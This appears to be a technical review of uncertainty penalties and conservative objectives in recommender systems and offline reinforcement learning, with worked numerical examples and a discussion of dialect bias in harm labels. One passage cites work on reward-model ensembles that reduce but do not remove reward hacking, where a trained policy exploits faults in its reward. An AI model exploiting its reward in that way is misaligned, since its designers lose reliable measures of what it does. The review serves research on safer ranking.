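H(s) is the entropy of what the old system showed next to users in state s, and β is its weight. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. If the old system showed each of four videos next equally often, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. If it showed one of them 97 percent of the time and the others 1 percent each, the entropy is 0.17. To estimate H, the method searches the logs for users who had just seen the same one, two or more videos in any order, counts what came next, and scales the resulting entropy to lie between 0 and 1.

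H depends on the state and not on the next video, so it affects a choice only through the states that follow. The policy learns to prefer videos that lead to states where the old system showed many different items. This is because where the old system showed only a few, there is no data on what else users might have liked.

On KuaiRec, DORL earned a total reward of 20.5, against 11.4 for MOPO. Its sessions lasted 26.7 rounds on average, and its share of dominant categories fell to 0.379. Its reward per round was 0.767, slightly below unpenalised MBPO's. On KuaiRand, the total reward was 11.9 for DORL and 10.9 for MOPO.

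The chosen weights suggest that the variance penalty contributed little to this. On KuaiRec, κ was 0.05 and β was 5, so the entropy term could add up to 5 per round to rewards that average about 0.8. If simulated training sessions can end early, a positive bonus in every round also rewards the policy for keeping the session going. On KuaiRand, κ was 0.01. A click is either 0 or 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25, and an accurate variance penalty would be at most 0.0025 per round, compared with an average reward of about 0.43. DORL's results are therefore evidence for rewarding variety, but they provide almost no evidence about whether penalising uncertainty helps.

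### What the quit rule builds in

The Matthew effect shortens sessions in these experiments because the experimenters wrote a rule that ends a session when a category repeats, and a policy that concentrates on popular categories repeats them. The drop from 15.6 rounds to 12.8 shows that the penalty concentrates recommendations, but not that real users would leave sooner.

Gao and colleagues offer some evidence from real users. They used the logs of 27,285 Kuaishou users and 120,322 listeners on the music service Last.fm to calculate how often each person encountered the same category or artist in a day. They compared this repeat rate with the chance that the person came back the next day. To avoid confusing repetition with heavy use, they grouped people by how much they watched or listened. In nearly every group, fewer people returned as the repeat rate rose.

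This is a correlation, and people who get repetitive feeds may differ in other ways from people who don't. Judging by the data, the quit rule is also much too harsh. In the paper's example of the repeat rate, a user watches 20 videos from three categories in a day. Under the quit rule, that user would have to start a new session every three or four videos.

The results depend heavily on the rule. By a rough calculation, if every session ran for 30 rounds and each method kept the same reward per round, MOPO would earn 26.8 on KuaiRec, MBPO 23.1 and DORL 23.0, and the penalty would look like a clear success. This overestimates MOPO's reward, because the best videos run out as a session goes on. When Gao and colleagues varied the length of the window, other simulator-based methods could beat DORL with a window of one round, but DORL beat them all once the window was longer than three.

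ROLeR's experiments provide a cleaner check because every session ran the full 30 rounds on two of their datasets, Coat (clothing ratings) and Yahoo (music ratings). On Coat, MBPO and MOPO tied at 71.2. On Yahoo, the penalty raised the total from 64.6 to 65.5. Without early endings, the penalty did no harm, but most of its benefit disappeared too. A bandit that used an optimistic upper bound on reward scored 73.7 on Coat and 66.8 on Yahoo, beating MOPO on both. Optimism may not be the reason, because this bandit also chooses items differently, and a bandit with no margin at all beat MOPO on Coat.

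The ROLeR experiments also included a reference policy trained on the true test rewards, which removed uncertainty about the rewards. On KuaiRec its total reward was 36.7, far above DORL's, yet its sessions were shorter than DORL's, at 23.6 rounds, and its share of dominant categories was 0.559, higher than MOPO's. Part of the concentration attributed to the Matthew effect therefore reflects what viewers like. A low share of dominant categories is good for the makers of niche videos, but it doesn't measure how well the policy serves users.

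### Predicted variance and disagreement

The penalty in these experiments also measures something other than its name suggests. Each member of the ensemble outputs a predicted reward f and a variance σ² for every user and video. Training minimises the average of

(y − f)² / 2σ² + ½ ln σ²

where y is the observed reward. For a given kind of input, this is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error of f. With plenty of data, that is simply how much viewers' responses vary, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic part would appear as ensemble disagreement, the spread of the f values across members. Gao and colleagues say that they penalise both kinds, but their formula sets u to the largest σ² that any member predicts, and the spread of the f values doesn't enter it.

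Two invented videos show the difference. Three models predict the watch ratio of each one:

| Video | Predicted rewards | Predicted variances | Largest predicted variance | Variance between the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 | 0.15, 0.16, 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.50, 0.80, 1.10 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Video A divides its audience, and the models can estimate this well from thousands of views. Video B is new, so the models have to extrapolate, and their predictions differ. Both videos have an average prediction of 0.80. The formula penalises A almost six times as heavily as B, although B's estimate is the one that may be badly wrong. A penalty on disagreement between the models would fall almost entirely on B.

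Yu and colleagues compared penalties on disagreement and on the largest predicted spread in robot simulators. In one task, a two-legged runner had to learn to jump using logged data that rewarded only running. The average score was −981 with no penalty, 3,577 with the disagreement penalty, 4,017 with the predicted-spread penalty, and 3,819 with a penalty on the simulator's true error. In another task, a four-legged robot had to learn to run at a 30-degree angle from data on running straight ahead. It scored 19 with no penalty, 2,256 with disagreement and 2,531 with predicted spread. When the logged data already suited the runner's task, all three versions scored about 6,400. So the penalty matters most when a good policy has to behave differently from the logged data, and in those tasks predicted spread did at least as well as disagreement.

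That result may not hold for people. Simulated physics contains little randomness, so the variance that a network predicts there mostly reflects poor fit, but viewers are unpredictable even to a perfect model. A recommender's predicted variance can include some epistemic uncertainty, and the shift towards dominant categories on KuaiRec suggests that it did, but nothing in the training loss makes σ² rise where data are missing.

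### The successors of 2024 and 2025

Later work on the same datasets has focused more on correcting the reward estimates than on penalising them. ROLeR finds the logged users who most resemble the current one and uses their average feedback on a video as its predicted reward. It measures uncertainty as the average distance to those users, so it needs no ensemble. The penalty is small for a user with close neighbours and large for one unlike anyone in the log. This distance is closer to epistemic uncertainty than a predicted variance is, but it depends only on the user, so a new video that no similar user has watched gets no extra penalty.

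ROLeR's total on KuaiRec was 33.2, compared with 20.5 for DORL. Part of that gain is unrelated to uncertainty, since changing how the network represents histories and videos raised DORL's total to 24.4. With the corrected rewards, the ROLeR team also tried subtracting the smallest, average or largest of the same distances as a penalty. These versions gave totals between 30.8 and 31.6, all well above DORL's. Better reward estimates accounted for more of the improvement than the exact form of the penalty.

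*DARLR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) updates its reward estimates during training. A second learning agent picks reference users who are similar to the current user but different from one another, and the system keeps averaging their predicted rewards into its own estimate. The penalty is the size of the latest change in the estimate, divided by a score for how representative the reference users are. DARLR's totals were 35.2 on KuaiRec and 13.8 on KuaiRand. They fell to 32.9 and 11.5 when ROLeR's fixed penalty was used instead, so the changing penalty helped. However, it misses estimates that settle on a wrong value, because the penalty drops to zero once an estimate stops changing.

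*Reward Balancing Revisited* (Shu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) replaced the ensemble with a diffusion model, which generates a prediction by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Running the model several times for the same user and video gives several predicted rewards. Their mean is the estimate and their variance is the penalty. The method, R³S, also adds a second variety term that covers a longer stretch of the session. Its total reward on KuaiRand was 14.1, compared with 12.1 when a DeepFM model replaced the diffusion model and 11.3 without the variety terms. Variety therefore contributed slightly more than the new treatment of uncertainty on this dataset, but it contributed less on Coat. Because the samples all come from one trained model, their variance mainly reflects the range of responses that model has learned to predict, which is closer to a predicted variance than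 to disagreement between models.

| Method | KuaiRec total | Reward per round | Session length | Dominant share | KuaiRand total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO, no penalty | 12.0 | 0.770 | 15.6 | 0.362 | 10.9 |
| MOPO | 11.4 | 0.892 | 12.8 | 0.479 | 10.9 |
| DORL | 20.5 | 0.767 | 26.7 | 0.379 | 11.9 |
| ROLeR | 33.2 | 1.229 | 27.0 | 0.444 | 13.5 |
| DARLR | 35.2 | 1.260 | 27.4 | 0.487 | 13.8 |
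| R³S | not tested | – | – | – | 14.1 |
| Trained on true rewards | 36.7 | 1.560 | 23.6 | 0.559 | 14.4 |

All of these totals use the same quit rule. Conservative Q-learning, which builds caution into the training loss, had a total of only 2.5 on KuaiRec, with sessions of about three rounds.

### Harm in place of watch time

If the penalised quantity were harm, longer sessions would no longer be purely a benefit. If each recommended video carried a 1 percent chance of harm, MOPO's sessions of 12.8 rounds would produce 0.13 harmful events on average, and DORL's sessions of 26.7 rounds would produce 0.27. Doubling the length of a session doubles the expected harm unless each round also becomes safer. However, if λ and κ are so large that most videos have a negative score, a policy that maximises the session's total score does best by ending the session quickly, which it can do in this simulator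 by repeating a category.

Predicted variance would also stop working as a measure of caution. A report either happens or doesn't, so its variance is h(1 − h), which is almost equal to h when h is small. Adding κ times this variance to the harm estimate gives

ĥ + κĥ(1 − ĥ) ≈ (1 + κ)ĥ

which is the same as multiplying the harm weight λ by 1 + κ. A video with 1 report in 1,000 views and another with 100 in 100,000 would get the same margin, although the first estimate is ten times less precise. For rare harms, the penalty has to come from disagreement between models or from a posterior distribution like the one in ridge regression.

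ROLeR's formula has a different problem, because it multiplies the predicted reward by one minus the distance to similar users. Applied to a harm estimate, this would reduce the predicted harm for the users the system knows least about. It would also improve a combined score whenever that score is negative. For example, a video with engagement of 0.3 and weighted harm of 0.5 scores −0.2, and a distance of 0.5 would raise that to −0.1. To account for uncertainty about harm, a formula has to add a margin to the harm estimate or multiply it by a number greater than one.

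The Matthew effect would remain, and it would affect safety as well as variety. Suppose a popular category has an estimated harm of 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.001, and a niche category has an estimated harm of 0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.008. At κ = 1 the cautious estimates are 0.011 and 0.012, so the system ranks the popular category as safer, although its estimated harm is two and a half times as high. If the niche category stays hidden, its uncertainty never shrinks. DORL's entropy term would restore some variety, but it rewards whatever the old system showed widely, whether or not that was safe.

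The same data also could not be used to repeat these experiments on harm. KuaiRec's test set holds about 4.7 million responses. If 0.1 percent of them were reports, there would be about 4,700 reports, or 1.4 per video, which is far too few to tell which videos are harmful. KuaiRand has about 156 random recommendations per video, which at the same rate would produce roughly one report for every six videos. The records cover nearly everything these users like to watch, but they would leave each video's true harm almost as uncertain as before.

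## Uncertainty discounts in two live recommendation systems

The Kuaishou experiments used simulated users. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has tested a similar discount on live traffic in its e-commerce business. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes the system, which selects and ranks product cards, short videos, livestreams and advertisements. Its targets are clicks, orders and sales, and it has no harm term, so its results, too, apply to harm only by analogy.

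### One reward model or three

A policy network builds each list one item at a time. During training, it generates 32 lists for each request, separate reward models score the complete lists, and the update makes the higher-scoring lists more likely. In live use, the policy again generates 32 lists, but the system doesn't use the reward models. It shows the list to which the policy assigns the highest probability. The uncertainty discount therefore affects what the policy learns but isn't applied to items during live ranking.

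The reward models learn from three months of logs, which record outcomes only for the lists that users saw. A policy that assembles new lists can find some that a reward model overrates. To counter this, ByteDance trains three reward models from different random starting weights and hands out the training batches in rotation, so each model sees a different third of the data stream. The score of a list for clicks, orders or sales is then

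R = μ − κσ, with κ = 0.01

where μ is the mean of the three models' scores and σ their standard deviation. The system rescales the scores for each target so that the best of the 32 lists gets 1 and the worst gets almost 0, and combines the targets in a weighted geometric mean.

A fourth target, the chance that a buyer purchases again within 14 days, is the only one that enters the mean without a discount for uncertainty. A separate model predicts it, because repeat purchases are too rare and too delayed for training on whole lists. Of the four outcomes, repeat purchase most resembles user reports.

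ByteDance ran a randomised live test of two policies, one trained against a single reward model and the other against the ensemble, with a control group that kept the previous production system. With the single model, the estimated sales value of the lists was 33.7 percent above that of the logged lists, and actual sales per user rose by 1.41 percent. With the ensemble, the estimate was 28.7 percent and the actual rise was 2.63 percent. The policy with the higher estimate had the smaller real gain, which is consistent with the optimizer's curse.

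The evidence for that explanation is thin. The estimated and actual gains measure different things, as ByteDance points out, and the ensemble's estimate varied by about 5.9 percentage points between days, more than the 5-point gap between the versions. Each live gain is statistically significant against the control, but the published tests don't compare the two versions with each other. For the gain of 1.41 percent to be significant at the 5 percent level, its standard error must be below about 0.72 points. For the 1.22-point gap between the versions to be significant, its standard error must be below about 0.62 points. If the groups are equally large and equally variable, both comparisons have the same standard error, which could be above or below 0.62, so the gap may or may not be significant.

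The 2.63 percent rise is also the main result for the whole OneTrans-GSR system, which replaced several ranking stages with one network. Over the same week, the system raised advertiser value by 2.06 percent and the repurchase rate by 2.03 percent. None of these figures measures the effect of the discount itself. Even the comparison between one model and three changes several things at once, and ByteDance says it does not isolate the disagreement penalty.

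### How little the penalty subtracts

With κ at 0.01, the penalty is unlikely to have reordered many lists. Suppose list A has a mean score of 1.20 and a standard deviation of 0.30, while all three models give list B exactly 1.19. The discounted scores are 1.197 and 1.190, so A still ranks higher despite the large disagreement about it. The penalty reverses two lists only if their means differ by less than a hundredth of the difference between their standard deviations. If the models disagree equally about all 32 lists, the penalty has no effect, because the rescaling cancels any amount subtracted from every list. The best κ in the Yandex click experiments was about 1.28, more than a hundred times as large, but the two coefficients aren't strictly comparable because the standard deviation there came from a posterior distribution.

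Any gain is more likely to come from averaging the models' scores than from the penalty. Suppose that 32 lists are equally good and that each model's scores have independent errors with standard deviation s. The top score from a single model will be too high by 2.07s on average. Averaging three models reduces this error to 1.20s, and the penalty then reduces it by less than 0.01s more. The penalty could matter more if training led the policy to lists on which the models disagree strongly, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

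Averaging three models, each trained on a third of the stream, can reduce only part of the error compared with a single model trained on all of it. If the errors came only from having too little data, each of the three models would have an error √3 times as large as the single model's, and averaging them would only restore the single model's precision. The gain from averaging must then come from the part of the error that depends on the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Adding a version with the same three models and κ set to zero would separate the effect of averaging from that of the uncertainty discount.

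The loss of coverage is equally hard to attribute. In an offline comparison, the share of novel items in OneTrans-GSR's lists was 1.48 percent lower than in the logged lists, while the number of categories per list was 6.93 percent higher. Both figures describe the complete system, which also has a separate reward for showing new items.

A harm term added to this design would need a fixed reference point. The rescaling compares each list only with the other 31, so the least harmful list would get the top safety score even if all 32 were dangerous. ByteDance enforces its strict business rules by blocking items outright while building lists, and a cap on harm would need to be enforced in a similar way.

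### Demotion for some users, promotion for others

OneTrans-GSR uses the same κ for everyone. But *Uncertainty-Calibrated Recommendations for Low-Active Users* (2026) describes a livestream platform that demotes uncertain items for occasional users and promotes them for frequent ones. In the notation r̂ − κσ, κ is positive for occasional users and negative for frequent ones. Suppose an established streamer has a predicted reward of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a new streamer has 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.05. At κ = 1, their scores are 0.19 and 0.14, so the established streamer ranks first. At κ = −1, their scores are 0.21 and 0.24, so the new streamer ranks first.

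Platforms promote uncertain items because showing them produces data. A frequent user will return many times, so the platform can use what it learns, and one dull stream is a small part of that person's viewing. An occasional user provides little data and may judge the whole service by a handful of streams. An occasional user's short history also makes every prediction for that person less certain, but by roughly the same amount for all items, so it doesn't affect their order. Demoting uncertain items for occasional users therefore mainly affects new or unusual streams.

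Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform, found a similar divide when it revived items that its ranking model had scored highly but that were never shown. According to *From Waste to Discovery* (2026), the share of recommendations that counted as discoveries rose by 8.91 percentage points among the most active users and fell by 0.03 points among the least active. This result does not test demotion, because the method does not measure uncertainty and inactive users have few such items to revive. But Taobao also decided that keeping these users and satisfying their main interests should come before discovery.

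In live tests on YouTube Music, *Breaking the Loop* (2026) found evidence for promoting items the model is uncertain about. It estimated uncertainty with SNGP, which gives a single neural network an output layer whose uncertainty grows for inputs unlike its training data. Of the changes tested, a bonus for uncertain items raised engagement with new releases the most over one and seven days, and it did not reduce engagement on the home page. How the system used the uncertainty estimate also mattered, since using it to give examples more weight in training raised engagement with one-day-old releases but lowered engagement on the home page.

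These results show a drawback of always penalising uncertainty. Uncertainty was highest for items with little history, most of them new releases, so a penalty in place of the bonus would have ranked new music lower. Established items from outside a listener's usual taste would have dropped less, because the model had more data on them. *Are Recommenders Self-Aware?* (2025) found that its measure of a model's uncertainty tended to rise when the recommended lists were more diverse, and was lowest for users whose interests changed least. A penalty on that measure would tend to favour narrower lists and to affect people with changeable tastes most.

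Promotion is harder to defend for harm. A frequent user who watches 50 streams a day meets 25 times as many harmful ones as someone who watches two, if the risk per stream is the same. A platform can still explore by applying the negative coefficient to the engagement term alone:

score = ê − κₑσₑ − λ(ĥ + κₕσₕ)

κₑ is negative for frequent users, and κₕ is positive for everyone. Take λ = 2 and κₑ = −1. A new stream has an engagement estimate of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a harm estimate of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.03. An established stream has an engagement estimate of 0.32 and the same harm estimate, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.002. With κₕ = 0, the new stream scores 0.36 and the established stream scores 0.29. The established stream ranks first once κₕ exceeds 1.25, so the platform can use κₕ to set how much unknown harm it will accept in exchange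 for learning about engagement.

A single bonus for uncertainty in the whole score would instead raise the score when harm is uncertain. If the errors in engagement and harm are independent, uncertainty about the new stream's harm would raise its score from 0.36 to about 0.38.

### When models agree and are wrong

Penalties and bonuses both depend on a measure of uncertainty that reflects how wrong an estimate may be. Ensemble disagreement reflects only the errors that differ between models. ByteDance acknowledges this limit in its own ensemble: "Bias shared by all ensemble members remains uncorrected." Models can share a bias because their training logs lack the same items or their training labels contain the same mistakes. *OneTrans-GSR* cites Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who similarly warn in their title that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking",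 in which a trained policy exploits faults in its reward.

Suppose M models predict the harm of an item. Each has an error with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two models on that item have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the error in their average is

s · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

while the typical disagreement between them is

s · √(1 − ρ)

As ρ rises, the error grows and the disagreement shrinks. For three models with s = 0.05:

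| Correlation ρ | Error of the average | Typical disagreement | κ needed to cover one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.041 | 0.035 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.047 | 0.022 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.011 | 4.4 |

An engineer can tell which row applies only by comparing the predictions with real outcomes. A disagreement of 0.022 could come from three accurate models with independent errors, whose average is off by about 0.013, or from three poor models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 and whose average is off by 0.047.

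The earlier pool of 100 items, all with a true harm of 0.20, shows how correlated errors affect a ranking. A single model with an error of 0.05 gave the chosen item an expected estimate of 0.075. Averaging three models with independent errors raises that to 0.128. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the estimate rises only to 0.083, and a thousand models would raise it to 0.088. Adding one standard deviation of disagreement to the correlated three-model estimate brings it to about 0.10, half the true harm. The errors that the models share distort the ranking because they differ from item to item.

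### Dialect bias in harm labels

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence for a well-documented shared error in toxicity labels, which mark whether a post is abusive or offensive. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English were associated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the error came from the labelling.

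Changing the dataset did not remove the bias. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, also in 2019, trained classifiers on five annotated Twitter datasets, and all five predicted abuse substantially more often for tweets in African American English than for tweets in Standard American English. If these classifiers were combined in an ensemble, they might disagree about many tweets but would still err in the same direction on this dialect.

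The problem extends to reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how these models scored paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The scores matched human preferences about 4 percent less often on the African American Language texts. The models often scored the mainstream version higher, and they steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language. These results suggest that newer learned scorers still have a similar bias, though the study did not examine ranking penalties.

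A margin for model disagreement doesn't correct bias in the labels. For example, two posts each have a true harm of 0.05, but annotators mark posts like the second, which is written in African American English, as toxic twice as often as they should. Three models that fit these labels well predict about 0.05 for the first post and 0.10 for the second. They hardly disagree about either post, so the upper bounds are close to the estimates. At λ = 2, the second post loses about 0.10 more from its score than the first, although the two are equally harmful.

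Scarce data can widen the gap. Suppose the dialect has a tenth as many labelled posts, so that disagreement between the models is √10 times as large, or 0.016 instead of 0.005. With κ = 2, the upper bounds are 0.06 for the first post and about 0.13 for the second, so the margin widens the difference between them from 0.05 to 0.07. The extra caution is a correct response to having less data, but it raises an estimate that was already too high and prevents no harm.

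Labels can also understate harm, and then a ranking system lets harmful posts through. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a second study by Sap and colleagues, from 2022, which found that annotators who held more racist views tended to overlook toxicity in anti-Black posts and to see it in posts written in African American English. If three models trained on such ratings estimate an abusive post's harm at 0.02 and agree to within 0.005, the upper bound at κ = 1 is 0.025, even if the true harm is 0.10. Raising the bound to 0.10 would take a κ of 16, which would push most new posts far down the ranking.

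### Which differences between models help

An ensemble is useful to the extent that its members make different mistakes, so the best way to vary them depends on which mistakes matter. Varying the starting weights reveals randomness in training. Training members on different batches from one data stream also reveals sampling error, so ByteDance's rotation is better than varying the starting weights alone. Different model designs may extrapolate differently where there is no logged data. None of these methods would reveal dialect bias in the labels, because they all leave the labels unchanged.

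Changing the source of the labels can do so if the new source lacks the old fault. The five Twitter datasets show that a new dataset isn't enough when its annotators make the same errors. Sap and colleagues' first study suggests that it would be better to train some members on labels from annotators who know the dialect of the text. One could also train members on labels from separate groups of annotators with different backgrounds, so that the members' disagreement shows which labels depend on the annotator.

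Another option is to compare different kinds of evidence. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for satisfaction with short videos at Kuaishou. Clicks, watch time, likes and comments are imperfect signs of satisfaction, and they often rank the same videos differently. The model predicts a score and a variance for each video, and an extra training loss raises the variance where the signals conflict. Pairs of videos with high variance then get more weight in training, which would otherwise be dominated by easy pairs on which the signals agree. Shao and colleagues report that the deployed system matched users' questionnaire answers better than earlier versions did. A harm model could compare reports, hidden posts, surveys and expert reviews in the same way, but it would still miss any harm that none of them recorded.

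A pessimistic margin may be the wrong response to this kind of disagreement. Suppose a model trained on ordinary labels predicts a harm of 0.10 for the post in African American English, while another trained on better-informed labels predicts the true 0.05. Their average is 0.075, and each prediction is 0.025 away from it. At κ = 1, the upper bound is therefore 0.10, the same as the biased estimate, so the margin cancels the benefit of the better labels. The disagreement is more useful as a reason to correct the labels or refer such posts to people.

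An audit can measure the bias without an ensemble. If reviewers who know the dialect check 400 randomly chosen posts in it and find 5 percent harmful, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. An average prediction of 10 percent for the same posts would be more than four standard errors too high, however closely the models agree. The platform could retrain every model on corrected labels and lower the estimate for the whole dialect, including posts the reviewers never saw.

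## Conservative objectives from offline reinforcement learning

The margins and penalties described so far adjust either a finished estimate or the reward used to train a policy. A conservative objective instead puts the caution in the loss that produces the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, that estimate covers everything that follows an action, so an error at one step can spread to the estimates for earlier steps.

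### How errors spread through long-run values

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, trains a function Q(s, a) to predict the total discounted reward that follows from showing video a to a user in state s, if the system chooses well afterwards. Each logged step contains a state s, a video a, a reward r and the next state s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

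The maximum is over every video a′ the system could show next, and γ is the discount factor. The log contains outcomes for only a few of those videos. For the rest, Q(s′, a′) is an extrapolation, and the maximum tends to pick one whose value the model overestimates. This is the optimizer's curse again, but here the inflated value enters the training target for the previous step.

Suppose 100 videos are equally good at every step, each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10, and there are no data to correct these errors. On average, the highest estimate is then 0.25 too high. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the next update carries over nine tenths of that error, and taking the maximum again adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.48. The error grows to 0.68 after one more update and eventually settles at about 2.5, ten times the error from taking the maximum once.

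Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a system can correct such errors if it learns from live trials. It tries the overrated action, gets a lower reward than expected and lowers its estimate. This correction never happens when the system has only a log. Recommenders are especially prone to these errors because they usually choose among more than 10,000 items, and the expected maximum of 10,000 normal errors is about 3.8 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 for 100 errors.

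With harm, the error runs the other way, and each update carries an underestimate back to earlier steps.

### The conservative loss and its reversal

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, adds two terms to the ordinary training loss:

α · (E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_log[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_log[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

E_π is the average over actions that the new policy would take in the logged states, and E_log is the average over actions in the log. Training minimises the expression, so the first term pushes down the values of actions that the policy favours, and the second, which has a minus sign, pushes up the values of logged actions. The last term is the usual squared error, which keeps the values near their targets, and α sets the weight of the other two terms relative to it. In one variant, Kumar and colleagues weight actions by the exponential of their current value, so the first term pushes down hardest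 on the actions with the highest estimated values.

If the model can store a separate value for every state and action, the minimum has a simple form:

Q(s, a) = y − α · (π(a) / b(a) − 1)

Here π(a) is the fraction of the time the new policy would pick action a, and b(a) is that action's share of the log. Suppose the old system showed cooking videos 90 percent of the time and stunts 10 percent, and the new policy would show each half the time. With α = 0.02, the estimated value of stunts falls by 0.08 and that of cooking rises by 0.009. Averaged over the new policy's choices, the estimate drops by about 0.036. Kumar and colleagues prove that this average lies below the true value with high probability, provided α is large enough to cover sampling error and the log contains every action the policy might take. The guarantee doesn't cover individual actions, as the rise for cooking shows.

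Reversing the signs of the first two terms makes the model pessimistic about harm. The adjustment then raises predicted harm for actions that are more likely under the policy than in the log. If the plain fit predicts a future harm of 0.05 for both kinds of video, the estimate rises to 0.13 for stunts and falls to 0.041 for cooking. The average estimate under the new policy is high enough to be cautious, but the model now underestimates the harm of the videos most common in the log. A platform that needs a cautious estimate for every item can drop the term for logged actions. The estimates then become 0.15 for stunts and 0.061 for cooking, both above the plain fit. The drawback is that the model is more cautious about every video.

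The formula uses shares of the logged views rather than counts. Stunts therefore get the same adjustment whether their 10 percent represents 20 views or two million, whereas an upper confidence bound would be almost equal to the estimate with two million views. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, the α needed for the guarantee falls as data accumulate, but someone has to lower it. With a fixed α, the loss penalises departures from the old system's behaviour even where data are plentiful.

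That can hurt performance when the old system often chose poor actions. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random behaviour in the logs of two simulated robots and found that CQL did worse as the random share grew. Good actions are rare in such logs, so the loss penalises them. CQL's total of only 2.5 on the KuaiRec video data is another reason not to assume that its gains elsewhere carry over to recommendation.

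### Value Penalized Q-learning

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Value Penalized Q-Learning for Recommender Systems*, a different team from the one behind DORL, put the caution into the target instead of adding terms to the loss. Their method, VPQ, trains several Q-functions with randomly varied learning rates and measures uncertainty as the standard deviation σ of their predictions. They compared two ways to use it:

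subtracting: y = r + γ · max (Q − κσ)

multiplying: y = r + γ · max (Q / (1 + κσ))

Suppose a familiar item has a predicted value of 0.50 and a σ of 0.02, while an unfamiliar one has 0.80 and 0.10. At κ = 20, the setting that worked best for VPQ, the multiplicative penalty reduces the values to 0.36 and 0.27, so the familiar item ranks higher. Subtracting with the same κ gives 0.10 and −1.20. Gao and colleagues argue that negative values destabilise training when all real rewards are positive, as they are here (0.2 for a click and 1 for a purchase). A smaller κ avoids the negative value, but it may not offset the overestimation that comes from taking the maximum over thousands of candidates.

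The tests used two public sets of online shopping records, Retailrocket and Yoochoose, and three existing models (Caser, NextItNet and SASRec) that predict a shopper's next item from the last ten. VPQ uses the Q-value of each logged action as a weight in training the existing model, which then makes the recommendations alone. Ranking items directly by Q-value gave the worst results of the four variants tested.

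Eight scores across the two datasets measure how often the item that a shopper clicked or bought appeared in the top 20, and how high it ranked. The table shows the gain in the sum of these scores relative to each model without reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Ensemble, no penalty | Subtracting | Multiplying (VPQ) | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caser | 5.1% | 4.9% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| NextItNet | 2.6% | 2.9% | 6.6% | 2.9% |
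| SASRec | 4.4% | 4.4% | 9.4% | 6.1% |

Subtracting uncertainty barely improved on the ensemble without a penalty, while multiplying added between 1.6 and 5 percentage points. On Retailrocket, the share of purchases that SASRec placed in its top 20 rose from 63.9 to 71.7 percent. In one case, Caser on Yoochoose, the share of purchases in the top 20 rose from 66.1 to 70.8 percent but the share of clicks fell from 46.1 to 44.6 percent. The ensemble without a penalty lost nearly as many clicks, so the drop is probably due to the reward, which makes a purchase worth five clicks, rather than the penalty.

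These tests can't show whether VPQ avoids bad recommendations. They score a list by whether it contains the item the shopper chose in the log, so an item the shopper never saw counts as a miss even if the shopper would have liked it. This measure favors methods that stay close to the log.

Gao and colleagues note that multiplying by the weight also has the effect of lowering the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, the effective discount factor is 0.64 for the familiar item in the example and 0.30 for the unfamiliar one, so the model largely ignores what happens after the unfamiliar item. This side effect matters more for harm than for sales, because ignoring future purchases is pessimistic while ignoring future harm is optimistic.

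A harm model would have to multiply by 1 + κσ instead, which is unstable. The effective discount becomes γ(1 + κσ), which exceeds 1 once κσ passes 0.11 if γ is 0.9. With κ at 20, an ensemble spread σ of 0.006 is enough. Predicted harm then grows with every update until it reaches the designer's cap, and all items at the cap get the same estimate. Adding the margin gives c + γ(Q_c + κσ), where c is the immediate harm and Q_c the predicted future harm. For the same γ, this raises the total by at most 9κσ. The added form is therefore safer for harm, although the multiplied form did better for reward.

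### Harm as a separate cost

All of these experiments penalised reward. Safe reinforcement learning comes closer to a harm term because it gives each action a separate cost as well as a reward. The aim is to find the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit. The work is on simulated robots and vehicles, where a cost might be a collision or a worn motor, but the pessimism applies directly to harm.

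Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, used the sign-reversed CQL loss. Their model, which they call a safety critic, learns to overestimate the probability that an action leads to a catastrophic failure. Before acting, the system draws an action from its policy and checks whether the estimate is below a threshold. If not, it draws again, up to 100 times, and if nothing passes it takes the action with the lowest estimate. The threshold depends on recent experience:

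threshold = (1 − γ) · (allowed failure rate − recent failure rate)

After a bad run the threshold turns negative. No probability can fall below it, so the system takes the least risky action it has found. Policy training also uses the estimate, adjusting a multiplier on predicted failure until the policy meets the limit.

The five tasks included steering a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it, and making a four-legged robot walk without falling. One baseline subtracted 10 from the reward at each failure, which is a harm term with a fixed λ, and another estimated risk with an ensemble. With an allowed failure rate of 3 percent, the conservative critic had up to 50 percent fewer failures during training than earlier safe-exploration methods, with comparable or better task reward. The ensemble also got close to zero failures, but much later than the conservative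 critic.

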